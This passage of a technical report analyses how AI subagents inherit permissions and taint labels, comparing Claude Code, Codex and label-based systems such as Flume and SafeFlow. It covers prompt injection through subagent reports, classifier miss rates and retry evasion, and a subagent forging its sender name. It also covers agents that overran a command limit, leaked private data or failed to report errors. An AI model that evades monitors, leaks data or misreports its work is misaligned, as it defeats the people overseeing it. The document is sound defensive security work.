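- **Trust in a project folder:** before version 2.1.238, Claude Code connected to servers defined in a project's subagent files without checking that the user trusted the folder. It now requires that trust.
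- **Separate copies of a repository:** a subagent can work in its own copy of the code. Before version 2.1.203, its commands could run in the main copy instead, for example if something had deleted the separate one. Such commands now fail.

Anthropic describes these changes in version notes, not in security advisories, and mentions no attack that exploited the earlier behavior. In the first two cases, the subagent's file could also specify a setting that Claude Code checked only for the main session. Flume's spawn call makes this mistake less likely because the monitor applies one rule to whatever labels and capabilities the caller requests.

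### Codex and OpenAI's API

In Codex, a child inherits its parent's sandbox policy, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. The sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and networks an agent's commands can reach. The file that defines a custom agent can set a different sandbox, for example to make a code reviewer read-only. OpenAI does not require the child's sandbox to be stricter than the parent's.

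The user's choices during the session override the file. If the user has switched to a more permissive setting, Codex applies it to the child as well, so even a read-only reviewer could gain write access. In Claude Code, a parent in bypass mode can likewise undo the limits that a developer chose for a child.

OpenAI's page does not specify whether a Codex child receives its parent's conversation or whether hooks carry over. It also does not describe any check on the delegated task or the result. If a child needs a new approval when no user is available, the action fails and Codex reports the error to the parent.

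The sandbox can still protect secrets without tracking taint. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes network access as off by default. While it stays off, no command from the parent or the child can send the acquisition terms to an outside server, whatever either agent has read, but harmless network requests fail too. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but hard to maintain, because every new capability needs configuration and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

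OpenAI also offers subagents to developers who build agents through its API, a feature that was in beta in November 2026. Each subagent has its own assigned task and context, but every agent in the tree has the same tools. A developer therefore cannot use this feature to give a subagent that reads the web fewer tools than its parent.

The developer's own program executes every call to a developer-defined tool, and the API identifies which agent made the call. A developer could therefore keep a label for each agent and check it before executing a call. The program could not block messages between agents, because OpenAI's servers handle them, so it would have to treat each message as passing on its sender's taint.

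### What comes back

A Claude Code subagent returns its final message, and its full transcript stays in a separate file for 30 days by default. Subagents can start their own subagents, by default up to three levels below the main conversation. In an interactive session, only the top-level subagent's summary comes back to the user. Codex waits for all the results the user requested and combines them into one response. In the API, the root agent writes the final answer from its subagents' work.

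Information can also reach the parent outside the subagent's final message. A Claude Code subagent normally works in its parent's directory, so the parent can read any file the child has changed. The parent could also open the child's transcript, since auto mode does not block reading transcripts. One of APPA's security failures happened in a similar way, through a shared system. A separate copy of the repository keeps the child's edits apart until someone merges them, but the merged files carry no label either.

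Before the parent reads a subagent's final report, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates the product's own messages or mentions permission settings. It adds a backslash to make an imitation harmless, or puts a warning line at the top, but never removes anything. The report also has a header stating that instructions in it don't have the user's authority.

These measures may help the parent model ignore an injected instruction, but they do not restrict what it can do if it follows one. Its permissions do not change when it reads the report, whereas a labelled return in APPA would lower the parent's label.

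An experimental Codex feature looks more like APPA's fixed return formats. It starts one worker per table row and can require each worker to return an object with specified fields. But in OpenAI's example the fields hold free text, so an injected instruction could pass through them.

### Checks in auto mode

By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for most interactive Claude Code sessions. Its reviewing model, called the classifier, checks a subagent at three points, according to Anthropic:

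1. **At the start:** the classifier reviews the task that the parent wrote, and can block it before the subagent runs.
2. **During the run:** Claude Code applies the same rules to the subagent's actions as to the parent's. Reads and ordinary edits in the working directory mostly go ahead without review. Most other actions go to the classifier.
3. **At the return:** the classifier reviews the subagent's work and final report before the parent reads the report.

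When the classifier flags a subagent's report, the parent still receives it, with a security warning at the top. If the classifier is unavailable, the report arrives with a note to verify the work. Claude Code is stricter about actions, which it denies if Anthropic's server fails to return a verdict. An unreviewed action can do immediate damage, whereas the classifier can still block what the parent does after reading a bad report. But the classifier has to recognize each harmful action separately, while a label would restrict them all.

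Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the CLAUDE.md files, and tool calls other than simple reads and searches. It doesn't send tool results, so a malicious web page cannot influence the classifier directly. The two-model pattern hides untrusted data from the planner for the same reason. A separate check on Anthropic's servers scans tool results for suspicious content before Claude reads them.

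This protects the classifier but leaves it without the information that a label would hold. The classifier does not see the contents of the acquisition file, or even the call that opened it. It can recognize that a message looks confidential, but it cannot reliably stop an agent from sending anything out after reading the file. Anthropic's default rules block sending sensitive data to outside servers but allow read-only web requests, and the URL of such a request can contain a secret.

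### How often the checks fail

The blog gu-log (2026) summarized the error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode in March 2026. The classifier works in two stages:

| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

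The second stage removed most of the false alarms but let through more harmful actions. This may be a sensible tradeoff for a product that people use all day, because many users would switch to bypass mode if it blocked one harmless call in twelve. The 17% figure comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In a later test by Anthropic, which the Hyrax blog described in August 2026, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while human testers blocked 143 (13.6%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

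Behaviour in ordinary use fits this result. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users rejected 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. Together with the test, the low rejection rate for permission requests suggests that many people approve individual commands without reading them closely, although a low rate would be reasonable if nearly all requests were harmless.

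Labelled systems share this problem because they also rely on people to approve exceptions. APPA's approvals for single calls give little protection if a person grants them all by habit. The higher rejection rate for plans is a reason to prefer fewer, larger decisions, such as the endorsements Kolluri and colleagues preferred.

None of these figures separately measures how well the classifier reviews delegated tasks or final reports. A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands might do better or worse on a paragraph of findings from the web, where a false statement can look like a true one.

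The classifier can also block one request and allow a similar one, so an agent that keeps trying may eventually get a harmful action through. Auto mode limits this by pausing to prompt the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If no user is present, the agent keeps working. A label check would refuse the action every time, however the agent worded it, if the labels and the policy were correct.

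## One delegated task under each inheritance rule

A manager asks an agent to read an employee's confidential personnel file for a performance review, summarize a bug report that a customer posted on a public website, and issue the customer one refund if the bug report describes a serious billing fault. The agent hands the bug report to a subagent. The public bug report and the refund come from an example in *APPA*. The personnel file is added here so that the task also involves secret data.

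Flume's notation makes the labels easy to follow. The secrecy tag *h* marks data from the personnel file. The integrity tag *c* certifies that only the manager and the company's own records have influenced something. Three places matter:

| Place | Secrecy label | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel file | {h} | {c} |
| Public website | {} | {} |
| Refund tool | {h} | {c} |

The refund tool takes only a ticket number and looks up the customer and the amount itself, so the company lets agents with *h* use it. The customer could still learn a little from whether a refund arrives.

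### A child that inherits the parent's label

The parent starts with S = {} and I = {c}, and reading the file adds *h* to S. A child that inherits this label cannot do its job:

| Step | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| The parent reads the file | S = {h}, I = {c} | not started |
| The child starts | S = {h}, I = {c} | S = {h}, I = {c} |
| The child requests the web page | S = {h}, I = {c} | refused, because {h} is not a subset of {} |

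Requesting a page sends its address to an outside server, so it counts as writing to a destination with an empty secrecy label. The system blocks the request even if the child's prompt contains only the address. HiStar's thread-creation rule and Flume's spawn rule both have this result when the parent has no right to declassify.

The company can get around the refusal in two ways. Someone who holds *h−* can approve the request, which is easy to judge if the manager supplied the address. Or the company can keep an internal copy of every public bug report. The child may read the copy, since data may flow from {} to {h}, and copying every report doesn't reveal which one an agent needs. The child would then have S = {h}, and it would have I = {} because a stranger wrote the report.

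Copying the parent's conversation along with its label creates further problems. Hu (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, found that some smaller models act on an inherited conclusion that the parent has since replaced, even when they also have the evidence for the right answer. An inherited conversation can also carry an attacker's instructions to the child. *When Child Inherits* demonstrated this in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework, and confirmed it with models from five other vendors. A child that inherits the label but starts with an empty context avoids both problems, though it still cannot use the web.

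### A prompt written after reading the file

Suppose instead that the child starts clean, with S = {} and I = {c}. The parent has to send it a prompt, but the flow rule forbids a message from a parent with S = {h} to a child with S = {}, so somebody who holds *h−* must approve the prompt.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes a setup in which a specialist agent sees only the parts of the coordinating agent's work that the coordinator pastes into the prompt. The prompt is therefore the only thing to check.

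Coordinators often paste in more data than the task needs. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling agent that returned a harmless appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent. The paper's benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. The typical scenario contains 29 private fields, and the task requires three of them. In runs with several agents, messages between agents leaked private data 68.8% of the time, compared with 27.2% for final outputs.

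These figures probably overstate the risk of leaks to outsiders, because they count unnecessary sharing between agents of the same company as a leak. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may be more selective about what they share. But half the scenarios contained no attack, so a parent can put a secret in a prompt even when no one has tricked it.

An approver can easily spot a salary in a prompt, but not a secret that affects only the wording. If a prompt has ten places where either of two phrases would work, it can carry ten bits, enough to identify one of 1,024 values. The company could prevent this by approving the fixed template "Summarize the bug report at this address" once and letting trusted software insert the address from the manager's request. The decision to send the prompt is also safe here, because the manager asked for the summary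 before the agent opened the file.

Retries increase the number of approvals a task needs. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a subagent that could not open a web page because the site did not allow automated visitors. The subagent did not report the failure, so the coordinating agent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. If the coordinator had read the personnel file, each reworded request would need a new approval.

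### Starting the child before reading the file

The parent can avoid the approval by starting the child first:

| Step | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| The parent sends the prompt | S = {}, I = {c} | S = {}, I = {c} |
| The child reads the bug report | S = {}, I = {c} | S = {}, I = {} |
| The parent reads the personnel file | S = {h}, I = {c} | S = {}, I = {} |
| The parent sends a follow-up question | S = {h}, I = {c} | must add *h* to receive it |

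The first prompt cannot contain anything from the file, so nobody needs to declassify it. An Asbestos event process likewise gets its clean memory from a state saved before any private data arrived.

The follow-up question is a new message, so it carries the parent's new taint. If the child adds *h* to receive it, the child can no longer use the web. Even an instruction to stop would carry *h*, since the parent's reason for stopping the child might come from the file. The first prompt should therefore contain everything the child will need, including what to do if the page does not load.

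This order works because the manager listed all the jobs at the start. If the parent learned of the bug report from the personnel file, it could not start the child before reading that file, and requesting the page would reveal something about the file.

### What the answer does to the parent

Starting early solves the secrecy problem but not the integrity problem. The child has read a stranger's text, so it has I = {}. If it returns a free-text summary that carries its label, the parent's integrity label changes from I = {c} to I = {}, while its secrecy label stays at S = {h}. The refund tool requires *c*, so it refuses the parent's request.

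Returning the summary without its label would allow the refund, but it would also allow any refund that the bug report's author had triggered by injecting an instruction.

Losing *c* also affects secrecy. While the parent still has I = {c}, only the manager's request or the company's records can lead it to release information from the file. Once the parent has read the summary, an injected instruction could make it put the employee's salary in the next prompt. A policy that allows releases only from trusted contexts, a form of what Costa and colleagues call robust declassification, would permit the first prompt and block the second. An approver should likewise be suspicious of prompts that a parent writes after reading a child's report.

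The manager can let the task continue by endorsing the summary or approving the refund. Approving the refund is safer if the approval covers only that one payment, as it would in *APPA* or *Bounded Agents* (2026).

The system can show the prose summary directly to the manager and give the parent only the facts it needs to decide on the refund.

### How much a fixed format can carry

*APPA* has the child in its example return three fields: a ticket number, a severity and a component of the software. With 10,000 possible ticket numbers, 4 severities and 8 components, the child has

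10,000 × 4 × 8 = 320,000

possible answers, so one answer can carry at most

log₂ 320,000 ≈ 18.3 bits.

The ticket number accounts for 13.3 bits, the severity for 2 and the component for 3. The ticket number needs an upper limit because an unlimited whole number could encode text of any length. *APPA*'s format checker accepts number fields that have a limit and rejects those that don't.

An answer with 320,000 possible values is too small to hold an instruction, but it can encode any whole-dollar salary below $320,000. That would matter if the child had read the personnel file and its answer went to somebody outside. Ten such answers can carry 183 bits.

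In this task, the child never sees the file, so the 18.3 bits measure how much a stranger can influence the parent. A bit count is a poor guide to the harm, because an attacker needs only to choose a severity that justifies a refund or a ticket number that sends the refund to a friend.

The company can limit the attacker further by taking the ticket number from the manager's request. The child then returns only the severity and the component, so it has 32 possible answers, or 5 bits. The attacker can still exaggerate the fault but can no longer choose who gets the money. Unless the company endorses those 32 answers, the parent loses *c* just as it would with free text.

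### Why code that has finished still matters

Stack inspection, the security check in Java and Microsoft's .NET, allowed an action only if every function in the current chain of calls had the right to perform it. It did not check functions that had already returned, which is like assuming that a parent is safe once its child has ended.

*Access Control Based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) describes an attack that stack inspection misses. A trusted program asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file and then deletes the file with that name. The plug-in has no right to delete anything, but it returns the name of the password file. Stack inspection allows the deletion because the plug-in has finished by the time the program calls the delete function.

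Their alternative gives each piece of code a fixed set of rights, based for example on where the code came from. A running program also has a set of current rights, which the system updates whenever any code runs:

current rights ← current rights ∩ fixed rights of that code.

The current rights stay reduced after the code returns. Once the plug-in has run, by default the program can no longer delete files, so the attack fails. A bug-report subagent resembles the plug-in because it has no right to issue refunds, but its answer can determine the refund that its parent issues.

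A program can regain the lost rights through an operation called Accept, which should check the result first. Whoever writes the Accept takes responsibility for the untrusted code's effects, much as the company does when it endorses the child's three fields.

Abadi and Fournet also cover parallel work. A new thread starts with its parent's current rights, and when two threads join, the system keeps only the rights that both still have. In label terms, the thread inherits when it starts and reports back when it returns.

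Their method approximates information flow control by tracking which code has run rather than where data goes. A parent therefore loses rights even if it ignores its child's answer, whereas *APPA* doesn't change the parent's label when the parent abandons a branch. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann later criticized this caution, describing the method as safe but liable to stop authorized code from running. The method can also be too permissive. If a trusted program downloads an attacker's text into a file, another trusted program that reads the file keeps all its rights.

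### One refund with separate and shared logs

The one-refund rule concerns what the agents have done. Abadi and Fournet distinguish their method from systems that keep a history of sensitive requests, but they show how it can enforce some rules like this. In one example, a program may use code from either of two competing companies, but running one company's code permanently removes the right to run the other's.

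A single refund could work similarly. A small trusted function checks for the right to issue refunds, then calls payment code whose fixed rights exclude it. After the payment, the right is gone, and the policy forbids restoring it. This works for one thread, but if the parent starts two threads before either has paid, both start with the right and can each issue a refund. The system detects the problem only when the threads join.

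Event logs have the same weakness if each agent keeps its own. The following table gives the number of refunds that the customer could receive under three designs:

| What happens | Separate logs | Logs copied at the start and merged at the return | One shared log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child pays and returns, then the parent tries | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A child pays and the parent abandons it, then the parent tries | 2 | 2, unless abandoned children's logs also merge | 1 |
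| Two children try at the same time | 2 | 2 | 1, if checking and reserving are a single step |
| A payment succeeds but the confirmation is lost, then the parent tries | 2 | 2 | 2, if the log counts only confirmed payments |

With merging, the parent learns of a second payment after it has happened, which is useful for an audit but does not stop the payment. The shared log fails only in the last row. *APPA* suggests either checking uncertain results against the payment system's own records or sending each request with an idempotency key, an identifier the payment system uses to recognize and ignore repeats. The key should come from the customer's ticket, not the agent, so that two subagents cannot create different keys for the same refund.

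The software around the agents has to enforce the limit. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) tested a team of three agents that was allowed 20 commands in total. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four of five runs when the agents could see the current count. When the software refused the 21st command, every run stopped at 20. Five runs is a small sample, but the failures show that letting agents see the count does not ensure that they stay within the limit.

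The software needs little of the history to apply such a rule. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends storing a few values, such as whether an approval has occurred, and updating them after each step. For the refund, one value per ticket is enough, provided all agents share it. *Bounded Agents* adds a sensible safeguard by having the system refuse an action if it cannot reach its action log.

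### The cases side by side

The right to issue refunds should stay with the parent. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested coding agents and found that, in all 45 runs, a child could write outside the working directory exactly when its parent could. If a bug-report reader inherited the refund right this way, an injected instruction would have direct access to the payment tool. Keeping the right with the parent also simplifies the log. After the parent has read the file, its refunds carry *h*, and a clean child that tried to issue one could learn something from the refusal.

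| Case | At the start | At the return | Authority needed | Event log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child inherits | S = {h}, I = {c}; no web access | From an internal copy, free text leaves the parent with S = {h}, I = {} | *h−* for each web request; approval of the refund | Parent and child can both use it, since both have *h* |
| The child starts clean after the parent reads the file | S = {}, I = {c} | Free text leaves the parent with S = {h}, I = {} | *h−* for each prompt; approval of the refund | The child does not need it if only the parent can pay |
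| The child starts clean before the parent reads the file | S = {}, I = {c} | Free text leaves the parent with S = {h}, I = {} | *h−* for later messages only; approval of the refund | As above |
| The same, with a fixed format | S = {}, I = {c} | The parent keeps S = {h}, I = {c} if the company endorses the format | The company's endorsement, given in advance | Limits the number of refunds but not who receives them |
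| The same, with free text and no label | S = {}, I = {c} | The parent wrongly keeps I = {c} | None | Stops a second refund but not a wrong first one |

The fourth row is the best choice for this task, with the manager supplying the ticket number. The parent starts the child before opening the file, receives a severity and a component, and issues the refund itself under a shared log. Nobody has to approve anything while the agents work. The remaining risk is that a customer exaggerates a fault to get a refund, which can also happen with human staff.

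### Where the comparison with processes weakens

The secrecy labels in these tables work the same way for agents as for processes, because a secret that leaves the company has leaked no matter what the receiver does with it. Integrity labels are harder to apply to agents, and the first reason is the prompt.

When a Unix process calls exec, it names a program file, and the program then reads its data from elsewhere. To keep code and data apart, processors can mark areas of memory that must not run as code, and databases can accept a query separately from the values a user typed. A language model, however, receives its instructions and data as one stream of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* predicts that persistent attackers will always defeat defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

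This undermines the fixed rights in Abadi and Fournet's method. The parent and the child may run the same model from the same company and differ in what they have read, so the origin of their code can't be used to tell them apart. A closer equivalent would treat reading the bug report as running code that the report's author wrote, and reduce the child's rights at that moment. Integrity labels do this when they remove *c*.

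Agents also differ from Unix processes in how a child returns its result. A Unix child can return a small number when it exits, and the parent's program determines in advance what each number can cause. A parent agent reads its child's report in the same context it uses to choose its next action, so the report can change the parent's plan. Input can usually take control of an ordinary program only through a bug, whereas a language model is designed to follow instructions in text. The case for removing a parent's integrity tag after it reads an untrusted answer is therefore stronger for an agent than for a process.

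Marking the report as coming from a subagent helps only if the child cannot forge the mark. In *Ring-0 by Default*, a child wrote a false sender name into its own report. Claude Code and Gemini CLI changed the format of the report so that the false name could not pass as real. Codex CLI inserted the report unchanged, which made the false name indistinguishable from a real one. The test did not measure whether the false name affected the parent's actions.

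A parent can also reject a correct answer. *Lost in Delegation* quotes a coordinating agent that rejected its subagent's correct publication date for a book, 2016, in favor of its own, 2022. Labels record that an answer may have influenced the parent, but they cannot ensure that the parent uses a good one.

Agents also communicate in more ways than most label systems can track. A kernel handles every message between its processes. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) carries taint from one agent to another, and in its test the second agent's restricted call failed as it should, but it covers only messages that pass through the defence. Other routes between agents are common. In every coding agent that *Ring-0 by Default* tested, a process could read the environment variables of the same user's other processes, including any passwords stored there.

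### SafeFlow's labels for whole workflows

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) passes labels between agents to catch a harmful request that a planner has split into innocent-looking parts. For example, a check on any one agent could miss a theft in which one agent reads a file of credentials, another rewrites it, and a third emails it to an outsider.

SafeFlow works as follows:

1. A language model, with help from fixed patterns, labels the user's request. The standard set has seven labels, such as "sensitive read", "credential access" and "external send".
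2. SafeFlow copies the labels along every delegation and message, and adds labels for the tools that the agents use.
3. It holds back actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email outside the company.
4. Fixed rules examine the whole chain of events. They release the action only if the task requires it, its target has authorization, and the chain does not match a forbidden pattern.

A model can supply evidence for these rules but cannot remove a label. In Flume, a label records what a process has read, while SafeFlow's first step also labels what appears to be requested, before any agent has acted.

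Dai and colleagues tested 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks, along with ordinary tasks. They also varied the labels and how many of them could cross between agents:

| Configuration | Harmful tasks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.3% | 95.0% | 1.4% |
| 4 labels | 22.1% | 88.7% | 5.4% |
| 7 labels, of which 3 cross between agents | 22.8% | 88.7% | 6.3% |
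| 7 labels, all crossing | 12.7% | 90.6% | 5.9% |
| 14 labels, all crossing | 8.9% | 91.5% | 7.4% |

The third and fourth rows use the same labels and the same checks on each agent's actions. When four of the labels stayed with the agent that first received them, almost twice as many attacks succeeded. This is direct evidence that a child should receive its parent's labels, and label inheritance did not reduce the number of completed tasks. SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful task.

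SafeFlow still misses far more attacks than FIDES and ELBA did in their tests, though the benchmarks differ. Its labels depend partly on how a model interprets the request, so unusual wording can hide a risk. The most effective of four methods for disguising harmful requests succeeded in 32.3% of attacks. SafeFlow can also miss an attack when the record of events has a gap, because nothing then connects the reading of a file to the sending of an email.

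On the manager's task, SafeFlow would probably be more permissive than Flume. The child would inherit "sensitive read" from the manager's request, but it could still open the bug report because SafeFlow classes fetching a web page as a read. This avoids the main drawback of inheriting, but a tainted parent could leak part of the personnel file by hiding it in the address that the child fetches.

The refund would need the 14-label version, since the standard set has no label for payments. The 14-label version's payment rule checks the account, the amount, the authorization and whether the payment is needed. A second refund to the same customer could pass all four checks, so the company would still need the shared log.
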